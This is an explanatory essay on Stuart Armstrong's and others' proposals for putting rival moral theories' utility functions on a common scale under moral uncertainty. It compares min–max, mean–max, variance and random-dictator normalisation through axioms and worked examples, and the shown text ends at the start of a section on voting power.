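# Stuart Armstrong on comparing and normalising utility functions under moral uncertainty

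## Why uncertain values need a common scale, and the axioms Armstrong proposed

Someone facing moral uncertainty has to act without knowing which moral theory is right. One common proposal treats this like uncertainty about the weather. The agent takes the value that each theory assigns to an option, weights it by its credence in that theory (the probability that the theory is right), adds up the results and picks the option with the largest sum. The simpler rule of following the most likely theory goes wrong when there are many theories. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, point out that an agent with only 10% credence in the theory it finds most likely could choose an option that it is 90% sure is much worse.

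Weighing moral theories requires numbers, but the numbers from different theories have no common unit. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked on this problem with the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. He wrote it up in blog posts, including a short technical one, Armstrong (2017), *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, dated 27 April 2017. He published a fuller account, Armstrong (2018), *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, on 3 July 2018, but he calls it "old work", so its date doesn't show when the four of them developed the ideas. The posts present the version Armstrong prefers. His three collaborators instead argue for variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

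### The problem of scale

In Armstrong's example, an agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism, which values a population by its members' average well-being, and 1% credence in total utilitarianism, which values it by their total well-being. In an otherwise empty universe, the agent can create either one person with utility 2 or a thousand people with utility 1 each. Weighted by credence, the first option is worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2, and the second is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The agent therefore creates the thousand people, even though it has only 1% credence in the theory that favours doing so.

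The problem gets worse with stranger theories. Armstrong adds "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population, and gives it a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent. He also adds a third option, ten thousand people with utility 0.000001 each. Exponential utilitarianism contributes about 10²⁹⁰² to the sum for this option and about 10¹⁹⁹ to the sum for the thousand people, so the other theories' numbers no longer matter.

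One could read this as a discovery about large populations. Armstrong reads it as a sign that the sum was never meaningful. A utility function represents what a theory prefers and by how much, but the same preferences fit infinitely many utility functions: multiply all the numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to all of them, and the theory still ranks every option and every gamble as before. Total utilitarianism is the same theory if one counts well-being in thousands, so that the two options score 0.002 and 1 in place of 2 and 1,000. But then the sums are 1.98002 and 1.00, and the agent creates the single person. (The verdict flips once the unit for total utilitarianism grows to roughly ten times its original size, which cuts the theory's scores to about a tenth.)

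Suppose the agent has credence *p* in utility function *u* and 1 − *p* in *v*, and maximises *w* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. Adding a constant *c* to *u* adds *pc* to *w* for every option, so the ranking of options stays the same. Multiplying *u* by *r* gives *rpu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, which is generally a different compromise between *u* and *v* rather than a rescaled *w*.

Greaves and Ord make the same point with an example that gives total and average utilitarianism equal credence. One option is four people at well-being 50, and the other is sixteen people at 25. Choosing the sixteen raises total well-being by 200 and lowers average well-being by only 25, so the sum of the two theories' values favours the sixteen. If the averages are restated as 50 million and 25 million, the sum favours the four. Some philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that comparisons between theories do not exist.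 Greaves and Ord accept that maximising expected moral value is doomed if nothing constrains the scales.

Greaves and Ord list ways to put moral theories on a common scale. One uses the content of the theories: if two theories agree about some class of cases, such as the value of improving an existing person's life, their units can be set equal there and the same scale used everywhere else. Another uses only structure, meaning the pattern of numbers a theory assigns, whatever the options are about. Armstrong's approach is structural. Greaves and Ord also show that for a wide range of theories, as the number of lives grows, ranking options by expected moral value comes closer to the ranking given by total utilitarianism (or a close relative), even if the agent has low credence in it. They have only "some sympathy" with readers who take this to refute the method. Armstrong, by contrast, treats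 the dominance of such theories as the reason to rescale. If the agent has just the two options of his first example, and the gap between them counts as 1 for each theory, average utilitarianism wins by 0.99 to 0.01.

### The set-up

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare utility between people. Armstrong deliberately considers a single agent that is unsure of its own values. Agreement between several parties raises further questions about threats, extortion, trade and how the negotiation goes. These don't arise for a single agent, so the question of scale can be considered separately.

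His *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets the problem up with four ingredients:

- a finite set *S* of policies, each a full plan of what the agent does in each situation (Armstrong says "strategies" here), with no randomising;
- a set of utility classes, where a class [*u*] collects all the utility functions that differ from *u* only by a positive scaling and an added constant;
- a distribution *p* of credences over those classes, with nothing on theories that are indifferent between all policies;
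- a rule *f* that takes *S* and *p* and returns one utility class, the agent's overall values.

The credences never change. The agent learns nothing about which theory is right, a large simplification.

Moral theories are usually about outcomes, but Armstrong defines utility over policies. The companion post *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities* explains why by imagining an agent with two actions. One leads straight to a particular world, the other to a complicated lottery over a great many worlds. A theory may assign a different value to every world in the lottery, but an agent certain of its values needs only two numbers to decide, the value of the sure world and the expected value of the lottery. Armstrong thinks it would be perverse for the values of the individual worlds to start mattering beyond their contribution to that expected value once the agent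 becomes unsure. Defining utility over policies removes this extra information.

### The axioms

Armstrong then lists conditions that a good rule *f* should meet.

- *Relevant data.* Two utility classes that agree on every policy are interchangeable. If two theories differ only over a world that no policy can bring about, the agent may treat them as one theory.
- *Continuity.* A small change in credence makes only a small change in the combined utility. Going from 50% to 50.1% in some theory nudges the overall values. (The best policy can still jump. With two policies and two theories that value them in exactly opposite ways, the choice flips as credence crosses one half.)
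- *Individual normalisation.* A function *h* picks one utility function from each class without looking at the other theories or at the credences, and the agent adds up the results weighted by credence. Total utilitarianism gets the same multiplier whether its rival is average utilitarianism or egoism, and whether its credence is 1% or 60%.
- *Symmetry.* The labels of the policies, and the details of how the agent carries them out, make no difference. Swap the names "plan A" and "plan B", move every theory's values along with the names, and the verdict moves with them.
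- *Utility reflection.* The normalised version of −*u* is minus the normalised version of *u*. A theory that wants the exact reverse of total utilitarianism gets the same multiplier, and at equal credence the two cancel out.
- *Cloning indifference.* If every theory with any credence gives two policies the same value, deleting one of them changes nothing. Signing a cheque with a blue pen and signing it with a black pen should count as one policy.
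- *Weak irrelevance.* Suppose a proposal arrives in either blue or black ink, and the agent sees which before accepting or refusing. It now has four policies where it had two (accept if blue and refuse if black, and so on), though no theory cares about ink. Ruling out one colour, so that the other always appears, should change nothing.
- *Strong irrelevance.* The same holds when something else could happen that does matter, for instance that a quite different proposal arrives. Merging the two ink colours should still change nothing.

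Individual normalisation rules out the most methods, including the well-known solutions from bargaining theory, such as Nash's, in which the weight on each party's utility depends on the other parties. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, all five methods that Armstrong compares satisfy the first four conditions, so they differ only in which of the last four they satisfy.

He did not regard the list as final. The four collaborators also looked at a version in which the options can differ from the policies, to allow for moral considerations other than consequences. They looked at rules that return a best option or a set of permissible options instead of a combined utility function. They also considered ignoring dominated policies when setting the scale. A policy is dominated if some other policy does better on at least one theory and worse on none.

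### Why not full independence?

The irrelevance axioms are weaker substitutes for a more familiar condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that condition, an agent that would choose *x* from a set of options should still choose *x* after other options are removed. Armstrong gave it up because it conflicts with symmetry, as he had already shown in *No independence of irrelevant alternatives picture proof*.

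Suppose two utility functions have equal weight and assign five options the values (0, 3), (1.2, 2.6), (2, 2), (2.6, 1.2) and (3, 0). Swapping the two functions leaves this set unchanged, so a rule that treats them alike and avoids dominated options must pick the middle option, (2, 2). Independence requires the choice to stay the same if (2.6, 1.2) and (3, 0) are removed. But the scale and origin of each function are arbitrary, so we can halve the first and subtract 2 from the second, which turns the three remaining options into (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). This set is also unchanged by swapping the functions, so symmetry now requires (0.6, 0.6), which was originally (1.2, 2.6), while independence still requires the original (2, 2).

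Readers objected that the deleted options were not irrelevant, since they would serve as bargaining chips in a negotiation. Armstrong more or less agreed, and said his result could be restated as "any symmetric solution has bargaining chips". Nash's solution avoids this result because it starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail, which fixes a zero for both parties. An agent uncertain between two moral theories has no obvious equivalent of that point. Armstrong also thought that symmetry was a stronger assumption than the proof needs, and that it should be enough to assume that no single utility function dictates the result.

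Economists had reached a similar conclusion. The abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) begins by arguing that if comparisons between people must rest on their preferences alone, independence must be abandoned. Judging whether one person's preference for *x* over *y* is stronger than another's for *y* over *x* requires knowing how both people compare *x* and *y* with other options.

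A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* preferred instead to keep independence and drop symmetry, though they were more confident about dropping symmetry than about keeping independence. They objected to symmetry because real policies have internal structure. If the agent will observe whether some event *X* happens, a policy is a pair of plans, one for each case, and its expected utility is a weighted sum of the two plans' utilities. Shuffling the policies arbitrarily destroys that structure, so the shuffle is not a true symmetry. The commenter also worried that someone could rig the comparison in favour of a theory by adding impossible outcomes to the model that matter greatly under only one theory.

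Armstrong answered that the picture proof was a simple argument against independence, but he conceded that he had defined the set of utility functions too broadly and revised the formalism. The revised axiom covers only "stable" permutations of the policies, which turn every utility function that could arise from valuing the agent's possible histories into another such function. This excludes some permutations. For example, if one first action ends all choice, while another leads to one of two observations and a further decision after each, then every stable permutation leaves the policy of stopping at once in place.

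This answers the complaint about structure, but anyone who keeps independence must still reject symmetry, even when the agent makes a single choice among five actions. Every permutation is stable in that case, so the five-point proof still holds. The axiom of relevant data only prevents rigging that uses outcomes no policy can reach. A terrible policy that is available can still stretch a theory's scale, even if nobody would ever choose it.

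### The permutation argument

Symmetry settles one kind of case. If the agent has 50% credence in each of two utility functions, and swapping some policies in pairs turns each function into the other, nothing distinguishes them and the agent should maximise their sum. But this argument no longer applies if the credences are 49% and 51%, so Armstrong wanted a method that would cover more cases.

His example has five policies and two utility functions with no mirror symmetry between them. After suitable rescaling, though, both functions take the same five values, −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, only on different policies. The following arrangement of those values, made up for illustration, has that feature:

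| Policy | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| E | −1 | 2 |

In a parallel case, five boxes have contents worth −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 to the agent, who is certain of those values but doesn't know which box each policy opens. If *u* is right, policy A opens the 3.5 box and C the 2 box; if *v* is right, A opens the −1 box and C the 3 box. The agent's uncertainty is now about consequences rather than values, and the standard response is to maximise expected utility. The agent should therefore maximise *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, with the functions scaled as in the table, whatever its credence *p* in *u*. Here that means choosing policy C when *p* is between 25% and about 71%.

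Cotton-Barratt, commenting under the post, suspected that Armstrong was getting "something for nothing". He thought there had to be a hidden assumption, and guessed that it lay in how Armstrong matched the original policies to their relabelled copies. He thought a different matching would generally give different advice. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same advice. He was right, because relabelling the boxes moves their contents along with the labels and doesn't change what each policy yields under each theory.

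I​t seems to me the suspicion was sound all the same, and merely aimed at the wrong step.

The argument depends on an earlier step, in which Armstrong rescales *u* and *v* until their values match. Someone who holds that far more is at stake if *v* is right would multiply the second column by ten, and then no single set of boxes would work for both theories. The argument therefore assumes that two theories with the same pattern of values have the same amount at stake. This assumption is built into structural approaches, but a defender of content-based comparison has no reason to accept it.

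Armstrong thinks individual normalisation is correct when two utility functions are permutations of each other. This does not prove it correct in other cases, since a more general rule might agree with it on permutation problems and differ from it on all others, and he calls the result only "suggestive". The argument also cannot help in choosing a particular scale, because two functions with the same list of values have the same maximum, minimum, mean and variance, so every method on his list gives the same answer.

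## Armstrong's case for mean–max, and why min–max passes more tests

Few pairs of moral theories share the same list of values, so the choice of scale usually matters. Armstrong compares five methods. Each treats a utility function *u* as a list of numbers, one for each policy, measures how far apart the numbers are, and divides *u* by that measure. Some of the measures are averages, so they need a weight *q* for each policy, with the weights adding to 1. Armstrong uses equal weights by default but mentions that they could depend on each policy's complexity.

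| Method | Divide *u* by | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | max *u* − min *u* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean–max | max *u* − mean *u* | no | no | yes | yes |
| Min–mean | mean *u* − min *u* | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean difference | Σ *q*(*s*) *q*(*t*) × abs(*u*(*s*) − *u*(*t*)), over all pairs of policies *s*, *t* | yes | no | no | no |
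| Variance | √(Σ *q*(*s*) (*u*(*s*) − mean *u*)²), over all policies *s* | yes | no | yes | no |

Min–max is the only method that passes every test. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the five methods and is surprised at how well it does. He writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because the four collaborators found no method better than the others in every way.

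The economists Dhillon and Mertens had already derived min–max in another way. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a certain set of conditions together. Dhillon and Mertens weakened those conditions, applied them to preferences over lotteries, and showed that the only rule satisfying the weakened set is to put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. Their result is about people rather than theories, and it supports min–max only if one accepts their axioms, but it gives a reason to use min–max beyond its being the obvious first thing to try.

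### Why Armstrong prefers mean–max

Armstrong nonetheless finds mean–max the most appealing. An agent with a single known utility function tries to improve the outcome from what a random policy would give to what the best policy would give, and the mean–max gap measures the value of that improvement. Suppose a theory values three policies at 0, 2 and 10. A random policy is worth 4 on average and the best is worth 10, so the gap is 6. An agent that had no idea what its utility function was could only pick at random, so 6 is also the most utility, as measured by this function, that it would give up to learn that this function was its own.

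Min–max measures the distance from the worst policy, a perfect dystopia, to the best, a perfect utopia, and Armstrong doesn't see why the dystopia should matter. He suspects that including it also opens the agent up to extortion, though he doesn't explain how. One possibility is that somebody adds a terrible policy to the agent's options. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and can choose between policies worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number in each pair is the first theory's value. It picks (1, 0). If somebody then adds a third policy worth (−9, 0), the first theory's range grows from 1 to 10, its multiplier drops to a tenth of what it was, and the agent switches to (0, 1), even though nobody has carried out the third policy.

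But a terrible policy also affects mean–max, because it lowers the average. In the same example, the first theory's mean–max gap grows from 0.5 to about 3.67, and the agent switches just as it did under min–max. Armstrong's preference for mean–max looks better when there are many policies. If a theory values 99 policies between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, adding one worth −9 increases the mean–max gap only from 0.5 to 0.595, while the range still grows from 1 to 10.

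A commenter under the 2018 post also disliked min–max because it lets "extremely counterfactual counterfactuals" determine what the agent does. They suggested making one dollar worth the same on every theory. Someone replied that the value of a dollar reflects only how a theory behaves near the agent's present situation, so two very similar theories could get very different weights.

The commenter then found a worse problem, which arises when a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less the agent spends on the theory, the more utility the next dollar adds, so the method shrinks the theory's multiplier to hold that dollar's value fixed. The agent then spends even less, and in the limit spends nothing. The commenter still thought the method was sane for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

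In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, posted in July 2019, Armstrong put most of the methods into one framework. Imagine an agent with utility function *u* that can pay some utility to replace one way of making decisions with another. The most it would pay becomes the unit:

- under min–max, it pays to take control away from a nemesis that maximises −*u*;
- under mean–max, it pays to take control away from a random process;
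- under min–mean, it pays to replace the nemesis with the random process;
- under mean difference, it faces two outcomes drawn at random and pays to get the better one instead of the worse, and the unit is the average payment.

Variance doesn't fit the framework because it depends on squared utilities. The framework makes it easier to see what each method measures, but it gives no independent reason to count the payments as equal, because they are in each theory's own units.

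### Opposites and duplicates

Mean–max fails utility reflection because the average can lie closer to the best policy than to the worst. If a theory values one policy at 1 and three others at 0, the average is 0.25 and the gap between the best policy and the average is 0.75. The opposite theory values the first policy at −1 and the others at 0, so its gap is only 0.25 and its multiplier is three times as large. An agent with equal credence in the two theories should be indifferent between all four policies, but under mean–max it avoids the first.

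The average also causes the trouble with duplicate policies. Armstrong's example, with some typing errors corrected, has four policies worth (−1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) to two theories. The last two are duplicates. With all four policies, the first theory's average is 0 and its mean–max gap is 1, while the second's average is 0.25 and its gap is 0.75. If we delete one duplicate, the second theory's average falls to 0 and its gap rises to 1.

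That is enough to change what the agent does. Suppose it has 55% credence in the first theory.

- With the duplicate, (1, 0) scores 0.55 / 1 = 0.55 and (0, 1) scores 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, so the agent picks (0, 1).
- Without it, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so the agent picks (1, 0).

Under min–max both theories have a range of 2 either way, and the agent always picks (1, 0).

So listing a theory's favourite policy twice gives that theory more influence under mean–max and less under the other three methods. Relative to the first theory's multiplier, the second theory's falls by 20% under min–mean and by roughly 15% under both mean difference and variance.

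Armstrong thought that ignoring the cloning axiom becomes more reasonable if the agent has a measure over policies, meaning a principled way to choose the weights *q*. If the two duplicates share the weight that one policy would have had (a sixth each, with a third for each of the others), the average stays at 0 and the problem goes away. But weights based on complexity wouldn't automatically split this way. Signing in black ink is about as simple as signing in blue, so each version would get full weight.

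### Irrelevant information

Variance runs into a different difficulty, which Armstrong calls "a big worry". When the agent learns which of several worlds it is in before it acts, a policy's expected utility is the weighted sum of its plans for those worlds:

*u* = ρ₀*X*₀ + ρ₁*X*₁ + ρ₂*X*₂,

where ρ₀, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the probabilities of the worlds and *X*₀, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the values of the plans. Drawing a policy at random, with equal weights, means drawing each plan independently.

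The best policy combines the best plan for each world, so the maximum of *u* is the probability-weighted sum of each world's maximum. The minimum and the mean are weighted sums in the same way. If worlds 1 and 2 differ only in the colour of some ink, they contribute (ρ₁ + ρ₂) times a common maximum, as a single merged world would. Min–max, mean–max and min–mean therefore pass both irrelevance axioms.

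Variances of independent quantities add up with the *squares* of the probabilities. A world of probability 1/2 in which the plans' values have variance *V* therefore contributes *V*/4 to the total. If we split it into two identical worlds of probability 1/4, they contribute *V*/16 each, or *V*/8 together. This halves the contribution, although nothing of moral interest has changed. For a theory on which only that world matters, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so variance normalisation multiplies the theory's weight by √2, an increase of about 41%, while a theory on which only the other world matters keeps its old weight.

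Those two theories never conflict, since the agent can follow each in the world it cares about, so the change in weight makes no difference to what the agent does. It can make a difference when both theories care about the same world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, with two plans available in each. Theory A cares only about the second world and values its plans at 1 and −1. Theory B values those plans at −1 and 1, and also values the plans in the first world at 1 and −1. Before the split, the standard deviations are 0.5 for A and about 0.71 for B, and the agent follows A in the second world only if its credence in A is above roughly 41%. After the second world is split by ink colour, the threshold is about 37%. An agent with 40% credence in A therefore switches from following B to following A in the second world, only because it will see the colour of the ink.

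The effect compounds, so twenty irrelevant details, each equally likely to go either way and visible only in one world, would multiply the weight of a theory concerned solely with that world by 1,024. If the same amount of irrelevant detail turns up in every world, however, every theory's variance shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This is also why variance normalisation passes the weak axiom, which covers the case where the irrelevant split applies to the agent's whole situation. The problem arises only when irrelevant detail is spread unevenly, which is common in ordinary life.

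Mean difference fails even the weak axiom, because how much it shrinks depends on the pattern of a theory's values. For example, suppose one theory values three policies at 0, 0 and 1, and another values them at 0, 1 and 2. If the agent's whole situation splits into two equally likely and identical worlds, the average gap between random policies falls to 78% of its original size for the first theory and 72% for the second, so the second gains about 8% in weight relative to the first.

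(Armstrong's own proof sketch contains a slip. He glosses the formula for *u* as a mixture, in which a policy's utility has probability ρ₁ of being *X*₁ and so on, and denies that it adds the quantities together. If that were right, merging two identical worlds would leave the whole distribution of *u* unchanged and variance would pass too. The conclusion he draws requires the sum.)

Mean–max passes only because the agent learns about the ink before it does anything. Suppose it first chooses whether to stop or go on, and sees the ink only if it goes on, after which it accepts or refuses a proposal. Theory U assigns 1 to accepting, theory V assigns 1 to stopping, and both assign 0 to everything else. With one ink colour there are three policies, and both theories have a mean–max gap of 2/3. With two equally likely colours there are five policies, because going on now allows four combinations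 of accepting and refusing, and the gap becomes 0.6 for U and 0.8 for V. Under mean–max, an agent with 45% credence in U therefore stops when there is one colour but goes on when there are two. Under min–max, it stops in both cases.

### The random-dictator variant

Armstrong came to see the random policy as the weak point of mean–max. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, posted in September 2019, he asks what a random policy means. If an agent acts by typing an option's name, random typing produces "A" more often than "B'" because "A" is shorter. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether to treat these as twenty-one equal possibilities or to give the second option as much weight as the other twenty combined. Infinite sets of options also cause problems. He thought a more basic fault was that a random policy includes options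 that no theory under consideration would ever recommend.

His replacement is to draw a theory at random, by credence, and follow its favourite policy. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the best policies according to each theory, with credences *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the random-dictator policy is the lottery

*r* = *p*₁*b*₁ + *p*₂*b*₂ + …

Each utility function is then divided by the gap between its best policy and this lottery:

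*û*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ / (*u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*r*)),

and the agent maximises the credence-weighted sum of the results. A commenter on the 2018 post had already suggested using a random theory's preferred policy as the baseline for methods based on the mean or variance.

In the duplicates example, the lottery is now 55% on (1, 0) and 45% on (0, 1), and the agent picks (1, 0), however many copies of (0, 1) there are. Adding a terrible policy also changes nothing, because it isn't the best policy under any theory. The drawback is that normalisation is no longer individual, since each theory's multiplier now depends on the other theories and on the credences.

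The random-dictator lottery only sets the scale, and the agent still maximises the weighted sum, so it can choose an option that everybody ranks second. Armstrong gave an example of this in reply to a reader who worried that a random dictator would never choose such an option. In the example, *n* equally likely theories each value their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 1/2 and everything else at 0. All the theories get the same multiplier, so the second choice's total score is *n*/2 times that of any favourite, and it wins whenever there are more than two theories.

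Armstrong himself raised a more serious problem, under the heading "the rich get richer". A theory with high credence has a large share in the lottery, so the lottery is close to that theory's favourite policy. The theory therefore has a small gap and a large multiplier, and the agent then weights it by its high credence again. For example, if two theories have credences 0.9 and 0.1, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.9. The final weights are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, a ratio of 81 to 1, where the credences alone would give 9 to 1.

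With only those two policies, the agent follows the likelier theory either way. The difference matters when a third policy offers a compromise, worth say 0.95 to the likelier theory and 0.8 to the other. At 9 to 1, the compromise scores 9.35 against 9 for the likelier theory's best policy, so the agent chooses it. At 81 to 1, it scores 77.75 against 81, so the agent gives up a large gain on the less likely theory to avoid a small loss on the likelier one.

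Similar theories reinforce each other in the same way. If nine of ten equally likely theories agree completely and the tenth opposes them, the nine together again outweigh it by 81 to 1. Splitting one theory into identical copies that share its credence leaves the total weight unchanged, so this effect doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides its theories.

Armstrong considered using the square root of each credence instead. If the agent does this both in the lottery and in the final sum, the ratio between the two opposed theories returns to 9 to 1. But the result then depends on how the agent divides its theories. If it splits the likelier one into two theories with credence 0.45 each, the ratio rises to 18 to 1, even if the two differ only minutely. Armstrong noted that fixes of this kind have problems with continuity, both when two theories converge and when a credence approaches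 zero.

He wasn't sure how much the double counting mattered. That December, Armstrong (2019) wrote in *When Goodharting is optimal* that none of the standard methods was "fully ideal", because each introduces small distortions. He still thought it worth using one, because without rescaling, an agent concentrates its effort on whichever utility function is easiest to push to high values.

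## The case for variance normalisation

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in February 2020. They reject mean–max, which Armstrong prefers, and min–max, which passes all his tests. They judge the methods by how fairly each divides influence among the theories.

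The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed min–max for moral theories in 2000, calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". He defended it by comparing it to an election that counts every ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel. The other two existing methods began as objections to min–max. The economist Amartya Sen, writing in 1970 about comparisons between people, remarked that one could just as fairly assign 0 to a person's worst alternative and 1 to the sum of their utilities. If everyone has the same number of alternatives, this amounts to min–mean. In 2013 the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart equalised the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. Sen and Sepielli both thought any choice among such methods would be arbitrary, and neither recommended the alternative he named.

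### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that the choice isn't arbitrary if one method does best at giving theories equal say, meaning that theories with equal credence have equal influence on the decision. They give two examples of scales that fail to do this. If we set the scale so that total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism determines the answer to almost every real question about population size, and if we set it so that they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism does.

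In the other example, an agent has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and the rest in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on a life, the agent should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

Sepielli objected that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. The three authors disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say bears on how they really compare. They defend equal say for two other purposes: preventing a theory with tiny credence from determining every decision, and choosing a scale when there is no fact about how the theories compare. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) rely only on the second. They argue that if two theories are truly incomparable, it makes no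 sense to say that more is at stake on one of them.

That answers Sepielli for incomparable theories. The first purpose is harder to defend. If there is a true comparison, and far more is at stake on the near-absolutist view, an agent that rescales that view no longer maximises expected choiceworthiness and needs a further reason for rescaling.

### Lopsided theories

The case against mean–max is that it fails utility reflection, and the failure gets worse as theories become more lopsided. With ten equally weighted options, a theory that assigns 0 to nine of them and −10 to the other has a mean–max gap of 1, while a theory that assigns 0 to nine and +10 to the other has a gap of 9. The first theory therefore gets nine times the weight of the second. Both have a standard deviation of 3, so variance normalisation gives them the same weight.

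If the same option is the odd one out in both theories, an agent can have 89% credence that it is far better than the others and still avoid it. The 11% credence that it is far worse contributes 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 against it, while the 89% contributes only 0.89 × 10/9 ≈ 0.99 in its favour.

Armstrong's rationale for mean–max gives a reason to treat rare excellent options differently from rare terrible ones, though MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord see none. His unit is the amount a theory gains when the agent takes its best option instead of a random one. A random choice has a nine in ten chance of being fine on the first theory, but only a one in ten chance of hitting the single good option on the second. Mean–max sets the gain from random to best at 1 in both cases, so every theory gains equally from full control of the decision, which is arguably also a kind of equal say.

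Exact opposites are still a problem for it. A theory and its opposite agree about the size of every difference between options and disagree only about the direction, so it is hard to see what could justify putting them on different scales. Armstrong could reply that few people have serious credence in both a theory and its exact opposite. But his symmetry axiom extends the problem to other pairs of theories, because it requires the same multiplier for any two theories with the same list of values, whichever options those values belong to. A theory with one terrible option therefore gets nine times the weight of a theory with one equally splendid option, even if the theories are about different things.

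### Sophie and the murderer

Min–max normalisation treats a theory and its mirror image alike. Its fault, according to the 2020 paper, is that it depends only on a theory's best and worst options, not on how the others are spread out. This favours theories with only two categories of option, such as permissible and forbidden.

The paper's example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under min–max, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If her family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth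 4 on a range of 20 billion. Sophie may therefore lie only if her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

Variance normalisation gives the absolutist theory less weight relative to the utilitarian one, as the authors want. They argue from diagrams, though, and give no figure for Sophie. Whether she may lie depends on how common the extreme outcomes are.

Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, while on the utilitarian theory one option in a trillion is at the extremes, ten billion lives from the middle, and all the others are about ten lives from it. The rare extremes alone bring the utilitarian standard deviation to about 10,000 lives. Lying is then 2 standard deviations worse than telling the truth on the absolutist theory, and 0.0004 of a standard deviation better on the utilitarian one because it saves the family. Sophie may lie if her credence in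 absolutism is below about 0.02%. This threshold is a million times higher than under min–max, but with 1% credence in absolutism she still has to tell the murderer the truth.

The outliers have this effect because variance squares them. The paper also introduces a method that equalises the average distance between an option and the median option, without squaring. In the same example that distance is about ten lives, so saving the family gains 0.4 units and lying loses 2. Sophie may therefore lie if her credence in absolutism is below about 17%. Mean difference, which also avoids squaring, permits the lie when her credence is 1%. So the example counts against min–max, but it doesn't favour variance over these two methods. The authors find it unclear which of the three handles such cases best, and they base their conclusion on two formal arguments.

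### Distance from indifference

A theory that values all options equally never affects what the agent does, so the first argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from indifference. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its values for options A and B. The indifferent theories form the diagonal where the coordinates are equal. In the paper's example, one theory values A and B at −4 and 1, and another values them at 3 and 4. The first point is about 3.54 from the diagonal and the second about 0.71, so we must scale the first theory down to a fifth of its size relative to the second to give them equal influence.

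The same construction works for any finite number of options *n*, if they all have equal weight. The nearest indifferent theory is the one that gives every option the original theory's average value, and the distance to it is

√(Σ (*u*(*s*) − mean *u*)²) = √*n* × the standard deviation of *u*.

The paper's proof leaves out the factor √*n* and gives the distance as the standard deviation. The slip is harmless because *n* is the same for every theory, so equal distance still means equal variance.

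This uses ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but distance can be measured in other ways. If we add up the absolute differences between a theory and the nearest indifferent one, equal say means equal average distance from the median. If we take only the largest difference, the distance is half the theory's range, and equal say leads to min–max normalisation. Suppose one theory values three options at 0, 0 and 6, and another values them at 0, 3 and 6. Both have summed differences of 6 and a largest difference of 3, so they get equal weight on either measure. Their Euclidean distances are about 4.90 and 4.24, so variance normalisation gives the second theory about 15% more weight.

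MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right one. In its favour, they point out that it is the only one in a large family of distances that treats all directions in the space equally. But every distance in the family already treats the options themselves alike. The other directions are mixtures of options, and it is unclear why a moral comparison should treat a mixture exactly like a single option.

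The authors say the argument at least rules out mean–max and min–mean. But it does so only because a distance, in the usual sense, is the same in both directions, so a theory and its opposite get equal weight. The mean–max gap has the other main properties of a distance: it is zero only for an indifferent theory, it doubles when the theory's values double, and the gap for the sum of two theories is never larger than the sum of their gaps. Anyone who already accepts unequal treatment of opposites can therefore use it as a distance that depends on direction, as walking time does on a hill.

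### Voting power

The second argument gives a reason for the squaring. In the study of elections, a person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result, assuming that every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. For a moral theory, the equivalent of one more vote is a tiny increase in credence.

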